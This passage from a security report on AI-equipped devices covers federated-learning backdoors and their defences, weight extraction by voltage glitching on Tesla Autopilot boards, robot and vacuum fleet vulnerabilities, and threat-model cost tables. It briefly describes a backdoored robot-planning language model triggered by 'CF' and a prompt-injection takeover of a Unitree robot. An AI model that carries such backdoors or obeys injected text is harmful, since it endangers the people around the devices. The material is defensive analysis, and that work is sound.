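For the word predictor, 8 malicious participants were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. An attack that altered only the training data needed either 400 or about 2,000 malicious participants, as the paper gives both numbers.

An attack that can succeed in a single round still can't start until the server selects one of the attacker's devices. With 8 malicious devices among 80,000 and 100 selected per round, this happens about once in 100 rounds. If a phone keyboard has 10 million users and the server selects 1,000 per round, a single malicious phone would be selected once in 10,000 rounds on average.

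In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested a harder case for the attacker, in which honest users also had correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attack targeted. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 writers and tried to make the network read certain writers' sevens as ones. The attack worked much less well when the attacker controlled less than 1% of the users.

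Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that real attackers would control a far smaller share of devices than many earlier studies assumed. Those studies assumed up to 25%, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% realistic for an attacker who only alters data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into phones and alters the weights they send back. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of $25 each. The attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app, and could make more money by using the hijacked phones for bank fraud.

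The following table shows their results for attacks that aim to lower accuracy in general, with a server that simply averages the updates.

| Dataset | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% of devices | Altered weights, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

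Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That description fits altered data but overstates the robustness to altered weights, since one malicious device in 10,000 lowered the handwriting classifier's accuracy by ten percentage points. These tests also don't cover backdoors, which may need fewer devices.

The realistic shares come from phone apps with enormous numbers of users and don't apply to small product lines. If a manufacturer has sold 1,000 cameras that train together, an attacker who buys ten of them at 100 dollars each controls 1% of the fleet for 1,000 dollars. Joint training is therefore riskier for a small fleet than for a large one, at least if the manufacturer uses no defence. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practical systems than gradually poisoning the network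 over many rounds.

### Clipping, medians and noise

Model replacement requires an unusually large update, so the server can counter it by limiting the size of updates. The server measures the length (norm) of each update, treating all the weight changes as one long vector, and scales down any update that exceeds a bound. In the digit experiment, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. A bound of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. Because the attacker had to multiply his change by 30, the bound limited the original change to a norm of 0.1, which was too small to insert the backdoor.

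Clipping takes little computation, and in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison it gave 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as plain averaging. When they attacked servers that used defences of this kind, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of devices were malicious.

Clipping works less well against some backdoors in text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping left the accuracy of three backdoors in a Reddit word predictor at 60% to 70%. Adding a little random noise to the clipped updates lowered the first from 62% to 57% and the second from 60% to 55%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also found that bounds and noise strong enough to stop their attack on word prediction greatly reduced the network's ordinary accuracy.

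The server can also replace the average with a statistic that extreme values don't distort, such as the median. In the 20-camera example, the five changes to the weight are −0.003, −0.002, 0.001, 0.004 and 0.15. Their median is 0.001, so the attacker gains nothing by sending a larger number. But the median also ignores honest users whose data are unusual, and learning from such users is one reason for training jointly. Without any attack, using the median lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

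Krum, another alternative to averaging, adopts the single returned network that lies closest to its neighbours. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum helps the attacker. If he submits several backdoored networks close to the current one, Krum is likely to adopt one of them whole, without averaging to dilute the backdoor.

Newer defences try to identify the malicious devices. *FLAME* (2021) groups similar updates, clips them to a bound that shrinks as training converges, and adds noise. In *FedSurrogate*'s (2026) tests on handwritten digits, FLAME caught every malicious device but also flagged about 32% of the honest ones, while FedSurrogate's own method caught at least 99.5% and wrongly flagged about 1%. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20 to 100 devices, a fifth of them malicious, FedSurrogate's method kept the backdoor's success rate below 2.5%. Ordinary accuracy was 1.2 to 3.9 points lower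 than with plain averaging and no attack. These results come from the method's developers, and an attacker who knows the method may do better.

### Secure aggregation also hides the attacker

A device's update can reveal parts of its training data, so federated learning often uses secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of all updates. Roughly, pairs of devices agree on random numbers that cancel in the sum. For example, one camera adds 41 to its update and another subtracts 41, so each update the server receives looks random but the total is correct.

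The server then can't measure the size of an individual update, take a median or flag a suspicious device. The manufacturer can tell the devices to clip their own updates, but a device the attacker controls won't comply. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a device prove that a hidden number lies within certain limits without revealing it. In 2019, making such proofs efficient enough for federated learning was still an open problem.

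A manufacturer without an efficient proof has to choose between protecting users from its own server and protecting the fleet from a malicious device. It doesn't face this choice with cameras that only run a finished network, because nothing they send back changes the network on other cameras.

### The same network on every device

An attacker who extracts the weights from one camera has white-box knowledge of every camera that runs the same network, so he can prepare adversarial examples for cameras he has never seen.

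A digital adversarial example will fool every copy of a network that receives exactly the same numbers, because the copies perform the same calculation. A printed pattern is less reliable because conditions vary between installations, and the attacker has to bring it to each camera. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare adversarial examples with backdoors using the case of cars that mistake an advertisement for a stop sign. An attacker using adversarial examples would have to alter hundreds of billboards, but with a backdoor in the joint network he could leave them unchanged.

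Giving each device slightly different weights does little to protect the fleet against adversarial examples. In the linear model used earlier to explain transfer, an example made on one device keeps 90% of its effect on another if 95% of the weights' signs agree. Hu and colleagues' tests within the ResNet family showed that even separately designed networks share many weaknesses.

Variation is more useful against an attacker who flips chosen bits, since the most damaging bits on one device may be harmless on another. It doesn't help against the attack on biases, which needs only the architecture. A manufacturer could also divide the fleet among ten separately trained networks, so that weights from one device match only a tenth of the others. The attacker can respond by buying ten devices, and the manufacturer has to test and update ten networks. No one seems to have published a measurement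 of how much this protects a real fleet.

Encrypting the model with a different key on each device doesn't solve the problem either. An attacker can't use one camera's key to decrypt another camera's file, but he doesn't need to if both files contain the same weights.

Products from different manufacturers can share a neural network too, if they build on the same public or purchased model. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes an experiment at Binghamton University in which researchers planted a backdoor in a language model that plans a robot's actions. When someone added the letters "CF" to a request to cut an apple, the robot instead cut a plastic model of a hand with a plastic knife. The experiment involved one robot, but if a supplier's model were compromised, every robot using it would have the same backdoor.

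### Shared keys and servers

Using the same key on every device can make an expensive physical attack worthwhile. Spending 100,000 dollars on a laboratory to extract the key from one 100-dollar camera makes no sense if the key opens only that camera. But if 100,000 cameras share the key, the attack costs one dollar per camera, and the attacker may be able to reach the others by radio or over the internet.

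Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots, is a documented example. Its robots use Bluetooth to help their owners set up Wi-Fi. The robots encrypt the messages, but the keys were hardcoded, and security researcher Andreas Makris had published them in July 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. He and Kevin Finisterre then showed how an attacker within Bluetooth range could use the keys to take over a robot, in an attack called UniPwn. It affected the G1 humanoid and the four-legged Go2 and B2, according to TechRadar's *Calm down everyone*. The US National Vulnerability Database classifies the flaw as a hard-coded cryptographic key (*CVE-2025-60250*, 2025).

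An older Unitree robot dog, the Go1, contained an undocumented remote access service. Tenable's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) records that anyone with the right key could take full control of an affected robot.

Giving each robot its own key doesn't help if a server gives the keys to anyone who asks. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU, which needed the robot's own authentication key. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that Unitree's cloud service would decrypt the data containing the key for any free account, without checking who owned the robot. Unitree fixed this in July 2026, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). According to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*, nobody had publicly confirmed a firmware version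 that fixed the flaws in the robot itself when Laflamme published.

In the case with the largest documented reach, Sammy Azdoufal wrote an app to steer his DJI Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a PlayStation controller. When the app connected to DJI's servers, about 7,000 vacuums responded. The vacuums send their data through a central server, where each has its own channels. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Verge, says that the server checked whether a user had a valid login but not which vacuum the user owned. Azdoufal could see live video, hear audio and view floor plans of people's homes.

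DJI installed fixes on 8 and 10 February 2026, according to Dagens' *They paid $2,000 — then their robot vacuum could spy on them*. Because the error was on the server, owners didn't have to do anything. TechRadar's *DIY hack exposes massive flaw in DJI Romo vacuums* reported that some problems remained, including a way to stream video without the security PIN. Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

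| Case | What the attacker used | Devices within reach | Did it attack the neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | Key to a remote access service | Affected robots connected to the service | No |
| UniPwn, 2025 | Hardcoded Bluetooth keys | Vulnerable robots in Bluetooth range | No |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Missing ownership check on a server | About 7,000 vacuums | No |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Keys from a cloud service, then software flaws | Vulnerable robots in Bluetooth range | No |

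These are ordinary security flaws in products that happen to contain AI. An attacker with full control of a robot could presumably copy or replace its networks, but the reports don't describe anyone doing so.

In a talk abstract published by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao describe attacking a Unitree robot's AI with prompt injection. They gave its language model text that made it follow their instructions, which led to full control of that one robot's software. They used a separate flaw in Unitree's cloud service to reach any G1 robot connected to the internet.

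A compromised update service could cause even more damage, because devices install whatever software or weights it delivers. None of these incidents involved a malicious update. Manufacturers can limit the risk by digitally signing each update with a private key that never leaves their premises. The devices hold only a public key for checking signatures, so an attacker who opens one finds nothing he can use to forge an update. Signatures don't help if he steals the private key or gets the signing server to sign his file, so it also makes sense to send each update to a small part of the fleet first.

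### Spread from device to device

A worm is a program that copies itself between devices without further help from the attacker. Makris and Finisterre said UniPwn could spread this way, with each infected robot searching for others in Bluetooth range. TechRadar cautioned that any actual spread would depend on how owners configure and update their robots.

According to Хакер, Laflamme found that an infected G1 could automatically attack another in range, but he tested this with only two robots in the same room. The test did not show whether an infection could keep spreading from robot to robot. Now that Unitree has closed the gap in its cloud service, an attacker also needs each target's key in advance or access to its owner's account.

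A worm keeps spreading if each infected device infects more than one other, on average, before somebody cleans it. Suppose the attack works on 10% of the robots it encounters. An infected household robot that meets five others causes 0.5 new infections on average, so the outbreak dies out. An infected warehouse robot that meets 40 others causes four, so the outbreak grows until few vulnerable robots are left. Bluetooth's short range therefore protects scattered household robots much better than robots that work side by side.

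These reports describe no such outbreak among AI-equipped robots. In the two-robot test, the attack spread through Bluetooth software, not through the robots' neural networks. In the published experiments described here, a malicious device changes the networks on other devices only through joint training, where a server distributes the result.

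## How is the scheme applied to a real device, and where does it fail?

In December 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack on the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They took over the computer by disturbing its supply voltage at start-up, then extracted software, keys and user data. This single entry point enables attacks in several rows of the 2019 grid, and it is hard to say which column it belongs in.

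### The Tegra X2

Older Autopilot computers contained Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip that combines several processors. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked this chip on a development board.

The chip starts by running a small program from read-only memory. This program checks the digital signature of the next program before starting it, and that program can check the one after it in the same way. An attacker whose code runs at the beginning therefore controls all the later checks.

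Bittner and colleagues found that the first program contains a loader that Nvidia uses for testing, which accepts unsigned code. Nvidia disables the loader in the chips it sells, but only a simple check at start-up keeps it off. The researchers briefly lowered the supply voltage, which made the processor get this check wrong and let them run their own code with the highest privileges.

The equipment was cheap, but the attackers had to find the right moment for the voltage drop. Trying every possible moment once would have taken about 8.5 days. They cut this to about eight minutes by studying the start-up program, with help from leaked source code for an earlier chip. The first successes came after roughly eight hours of trying, and from then on the attack usually worked in less than two seconds.

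They read out the start-up program and several keys, and decrypted the next program in the chain. They didn't extract a neural network, but an attacker could use these results to decrypt a car maker's own software. The read-only memory probably also holds up to 63 keys, one per manufacturer, that protect secrets in the factory. If every chip in the series contains the same keys, reading one chip may endanger several manufacturers.

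Nvidia confirmed the weakness and told the researchers that newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. A software update can't easily repair the older ones, because the vulnerable check is in read-only memory.

### The Autopilot computer

Tesla later switched to chips of its own design. According to Keysight's *Hacking Tesla with Fault Injection* (2024), the Berlin team attacked a version called HW3. The team reports in the abstract of its talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), that it gained root privileges (full control of the operating system) and could extract arbitrary code and user data. It also obtained the computer's unique key, which identifies it to Tesla's servers.

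The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that the team bought the board from a scrap dealer. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart* reports that the board still held a deleted video from the car's previous owner. It also says the tools cost about 600 euros, citing the news magazine Der Spiegel. That figure excludes the researchers' time, and it is less certain than the technical results because neither the researchers' abstract nor the slides of a later talk give a price.

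The later talk, *Glitching AP4*, covered HW4, the version introduced in 2023. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report that mostly the same attack worked and that they met no new protection against it, although they had to remove more components from the board. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one every six seconds at 33 attempts a second.

Three older glitch attacks had similar success rates of 0.41 to 0.63%, according to *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), but each experiment took 17 to 21 hours and 12,705 to 22,118 attempts. The number of attempts per second therefore matters as much as the success rate.

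The car downloads its networks' weights in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them only in protected memory. But the key for the weights passes through the memory of another processor on the chip, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among the things an attacker can extract. With it, an attacker could decrypt the downloaded file without reaching the protected memory. The slides do not report that the researchers decrypted a complete network. The chip's most important keys appeared to be safe even after the takeover.

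Recordings from such a computer can be more valuable than the model. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla claimed that the crash data could not be found. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) reports that a hacker known as greentheonly then took only minutes to find key data, marked for deletion, in a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. The Spokesman-Review reported that the data showed what the cameras had detected before the crash. Under the 2019 scheme, this would count as a user privacy violation, although the victims' lawyers wanted the data and Tesla stood to lose from it.

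The table shows which goals an attacker can reach from the glitch.

| Goal | What the attacker gets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User privacy, one device | A deleted video and other user data | Shown on HW3 |
| Model privacy | The key to the encrypted weights | Listed as extractable on HW4 |
| Integrity, one device | His own code on the computer | Root access shown, no manipulated driving reported |
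| Denial of service | A computer he can switch off | Follows from root access |
| Integrity, several devices | Weights for preparing adversarial examples against other cars | Possible, not shown |

The researchers told Der Spiegel that drivers needn't worry, because an attacker would have to remove the computer from the car and put it back together with the glitching equipment. That is a good argument about integrity, but the need for physical access doesn't protect the model from a competitor or the recordings of someone whose car has been scrapped.

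Isakov and colleagues list abnormal supply voltages under invasive attacks, which they describe as typically too expensive. But the researchers who attacked this device used cheap tools and didn't open the chip's package. The board probing category fits their attack better, but it assumes that the attack leaves no evidence, and the researchers removed components.

### Does more invasive mean more expensive?

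Won and colleagues estimated the cost of several model-stealing attacks from the equipment used in the original papers. The table combines their figures with others given earlier.

| Attack | Column in the 2019 scheme | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a graphics processor's layers with a magnetic sensor | Physical side channel | $3 for the sensor |
| Cold boot | Board probing and invasive | Under $10 |
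| Voltage glitch on Autopilot | Invasive | About €600 |
| Recording a server's memory bus | Board probing | Under $1,000 |
| Power analysis of weights | Physical side channel | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Electromagnetic analysis of weights | Physical side channel | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Precise faults in the last layer | Invasive | Over $100,000 |

More invasive attacks do not always cost more. Physical side channels account for the cheapest entry in the table and two of the three most expensive. Cost does rise with invasiveness for lasers, the most expensive tool in the table, but not for attacks on the circuit board, where an attacker can often read the weights instead of reconstructing them.

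The difficulty of an attack depends on more than equipment. Evaluators using the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, rate an attack by five factors. The table applies these factors to three attacks. The entries for expertise are rough judgements.

| Factor | Cold boot on a Raspberry Pi | Glitch on the Tegra X2 | BarraCUDA on the Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
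| Time | One restart | Eight hours at first, then seconds | 10 days of recording, then decades of computing on one machine |
| Expertise | Moderate | High | High |
| Knowledge of the product | Format of the model files | Details of the start-up program | Architecture and compiled program |
| Opportunity | Short access while the device runs | Long possession | Long possession, plus a second device |
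| Equipment | Compressed gas and a memory card | Cheap electronics | Coil and recording equipment |

BarraCUDA, the electromagnetic attack on Nvidia's Jetson boards, is less invasive than a laser attack, but recovering a whole model takes more computing time than most attackers can manage. The Tegra glitch takes only seconds to repeat, so its cost per device falls as the attacker targets more devices. If an attacker spends 200 hours on development at 50 dollars an hour, buys tools for 600 dollars, and needs an hour for each device, attacking one device costs 10,650 dollars. Attacking 1,000 devices costs about 61 dollars each.

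A designer should therefore estimate how much effort each attack takes on the first device and on every further device. The effort for the first device matters most for protecting the model, because the attacker needs only one copy. User data has to be collected from each device separately, so the effort for every further device matters more there.

### A doorbell camera

Suppose a manufacturer plans to sell 100,000 doorbell cameras for $100 each. The cameras have the same parts as the one in the earlier example, and each camera's flash chip holds the model and the latest recordings.

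The designer first lists what is worth protecting. The scheme's goals cover the recordings, the model, correct alerts and availability, but not keys and passwords, which should have their own entry because they give access to the rest. The camera stores its owner's Wi-Fi password, a key that identifies it to the manufacturer's server, and perhaps a key for its flash memory.

The next question is who can get at the camera, and for how long.

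| Person | What he can reach | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Lens, microphone and radio signals | Minutes, but repeatedly |
| Stranger on the internet | The manufacturer's servers and anything the camera exposes online | Unlimited |
| Burglar or installer | The case, and the circuit board if he opens it | Minutes, or unlimited if he takes the camera |
| Second-hand buyer | The whole camera, with any data the last owner left | Unlimited |
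| Competitor | As many cameras as he buys | Unlimited |

The camera doesn't run other people's apps, so an attacker who wants to use its caches first has to break into its software. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) describes how researchers at Tencent broke into the software of a Tesla Model S in 2016. They got in through its Wi-Fi and web browser, used a flaw in the operating system to gain more privileges, and then sent messages on the car's internal network. A doorbell that accepts connections from outside needs protection against the same kind of attack.

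For each goal, the designer then looks for the cheapest attack, whether or not it involves the neural network.

| Goal | Cheapest attack | Defence worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Cover the lens or cut the power | An alert when the picture or connection disappears |
| User privacy, one device | Steal the camera and read its flash | Encrypted recordings, with a different key in each camera |
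| User privacy, several devices | Exploit a server that doesn't check who owns which camera | A check of ownership on every request |
| Model privacy | Buy a camera and read its flash | Depends on what the model is worth |
| Integrity, one device | Approach outside the camera's view or in disguise | A motion sensor as a second source |
| Integrity, several devices | Get a false update onto all cameras | Signed updates, sent to a few cameras first |

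None of the easiest attacks is specific to neural networks. An adversarial example, such as a printed pattern that hides its wearer, would still be useful to a burglar who visits many houses. But a burglar has little reason to prepare one as long as a sheet of cardboard over the lens works and raises no alarm.

### How much to spend on the model

An attacker can steal the model by the cheapest route, so making one route more expensive raises the cost of theft only until another route is cheaper. The following steps show how much each protection would add to that cost if attacks on the doorbell cost as much as they did on the devices where researchers tried them.

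| Protection in place | Cheapest hardware attack left | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reading the flash | A cheap reader |
| Encrypted flash | Cold boot | Under $10 |
| Signed start-up software that also clears the memory | Voltage glitch, or recording the memory bus | About €600, or under $1,000 |
| Encrypted memory and glitch detection as well | Power analysis | $1,000 to $10,000, plus a great deal of time |

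Encrypting the flash adds less than 10 dollars to the thief's equipment cost if the camera still starts from a memory card that anyone can swap. The second protection makes encryption worthwhile and delays each start by only half a second, the time needed to clear 512 MB of memory at 1 gigabyte a second.

The last step is a much larger obstacle, because it is so hard to extract a whole model by power analysis. But a thief who only wants a working product can instead train a student model on the camera's answers, and better chip security won't stop him. One such attack needed 20 million queries on small colour photographs, which would take about eight days at 30 pictures a second.

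The designer can compare costs with a simple rule. A defence that costs c for each of N cameras is worth buying if

N · c < (p₀ − p₁) · L,

where L is the loss from a successful attack, and p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities without and with the defence. Suppose a better chip adds 0.50 dollars per camera, or 50,000 dollars in all. If the model is worth 200,000 dollars and the chip lowers the risk of theft by 10 percentage points, it saves only 20,000 dollars. If the same chip lowers the risk of a 5-million-dollar leak of recordings by 5 points, it saves 250,000. The probabilities are guesses, but the rule makes the designer state them.

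For this doorbell, the money should therefore go to keys and recordings before the model, especially if the developer built the network by retraining a public one. Three details are worth getting right:

- The cryptographic hardware should hold the keys in slots that it can use but software can't read. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend this because the keys they extracted had passed through ordinary memory.
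- A factory reset should destroy the key to the recordings. Whatever remains in flash is then unreadable, unlike the deleted video on the scrapped Autopilot board.
- The manufacturer should disable its own test functions permanently, so that a single wrong check can't turn them on again.

Protection against glitches helps mainly against attackers who have little time. *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* describes an attack on four microcontrollers with defences against a single glitch. The researchers could inject four faults in a row within a day on average. A competitor can easily spend a day on this in a laboratory, but an attacker on someone's doorstep can't. Nvidia also suggested resin and metal shields over the sensitive parts of the board, but Bittner and colleagues point out that the attacker could build his own circuit board for the chip.

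Masking, light sensors and homomorphic encryption aren't worth adding to this product, because the attacks they protect against take more resources than other ways to get the same model or recordings.

### Where the scheme misplaces attacks

The scheme works for the doorbell because a designer can fill in the rows without deciding exactly where each column ends. Published attacks are harder to classify for several reasons.

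Some columns describe where the attacker works, such as "board probing", and others describe how the attacker gets information, such as "physical side channel". Recording addresses on a memory bus therefore fits either column. Cold-boot attacks also appear in two columns.

The scheme also doesn't separate passive attacks, which only observe the device, from active attacks, which disturb it. As a result, it classifies Rowhammer, an active attack, as a physical side channel. The distinction matters for defence because a checksum can detect a changed weight but can't detect a coil that only measures the device's emissions.

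The scheme has no level for an attacker who can run or read software on the device. Copying model files and using root access on the Autopilot computer would both belong at such a level.

Finally, a cell can't show that one attack prepares for another. The Autopilot attack starts on the board and continues in software. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) combined electromagnetic faults with a software attack to run their own code on gateway computers from Volkswagen and BMW. Both attacks use faults to get into the software, but they differ in how much access they need, because Pozzobon and colleagues made no changes to the hardware.

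### Possible repairs

The following repairs are this report's own suggestions, and nobody has tested them on a large collection of attacks. The second borrows from Mohammadi and colleagues' classification of side channels, and the last from the Common Criteria.

- Define each column by the barrier the attacker has to pass. At the interface, he uses normal inputs and outputs, including their timing. With local software access, he runs or reads software on the device. Nearby, he works from outside the closed case. On the board, he has opened the case but no chip. Inside the chip, he has opened its package.
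- Mark each step as "observe" or "disturb".
- Write an attack with several steps as a path rather than a single cell.
- Let every goal apply to one device or several. This adds the missing row for denial of service across a fleet.
- Note the cost of the first device separately from the cost of each further device, and include time and knowledge as well as equipment.

The table applies the first three repairs to attacks that the 2019 scheme handles badly.

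| Attack | 2019 scheme | Repaired scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Cold boot on a Raspberry Pi | Board probing and invasive | Board, disturb → local software, observe |
| Rowhammer | Physical side channel | Local software, disturb |
| Recording memory addresses | Physical side channel and board probing | Board, observe |
| Coil on a Jetson board | Physical side channel | Board, observe |
| Reading power counters with a program | Physical side channel | Local software, observe |
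| Copying a model file from an app | No column | Local software, observe |
| Voltage glitch on Autopilot | Invasive | Board, disturb → local software, observe |

A designer can also use an attack path to see where a defence could interrupt it. Glitch detection blocks the first step of the Autopilot attack, and keys that software can't read limit what the attacker gains from the second. The designer can then compare the cost of the two defences.

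These repairs create new problems. With some chips, an attacker can aim a laser at the silicon after removing only a fan and a heat spreader. Because the attacker hasn't opened a package, the repaired scheme classifies the attack as board-level, the same category as probing a wire. The 2019 scheme classifies it as invasive, which describes it better.

The repaired scheme is also larger. Five columns, two marks, four goals and two sizes of target give 80 combinations before counting paths, compared with 36 cells in the original grid. A team that includes people who know nothing about chips can fill in the original on one page in a meeting.

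The original grid also exposes gaps, such as the cold-boot attack that nobody had tried in 2019, better than a list of paths, which contains only attacks already thought of. Costs go out of date faster than descriptions of access, as the falling price of recording a memory bus shows. A designer can therefore start with the 2019 grid and write out paths and prices only for the cells that matter to the product.
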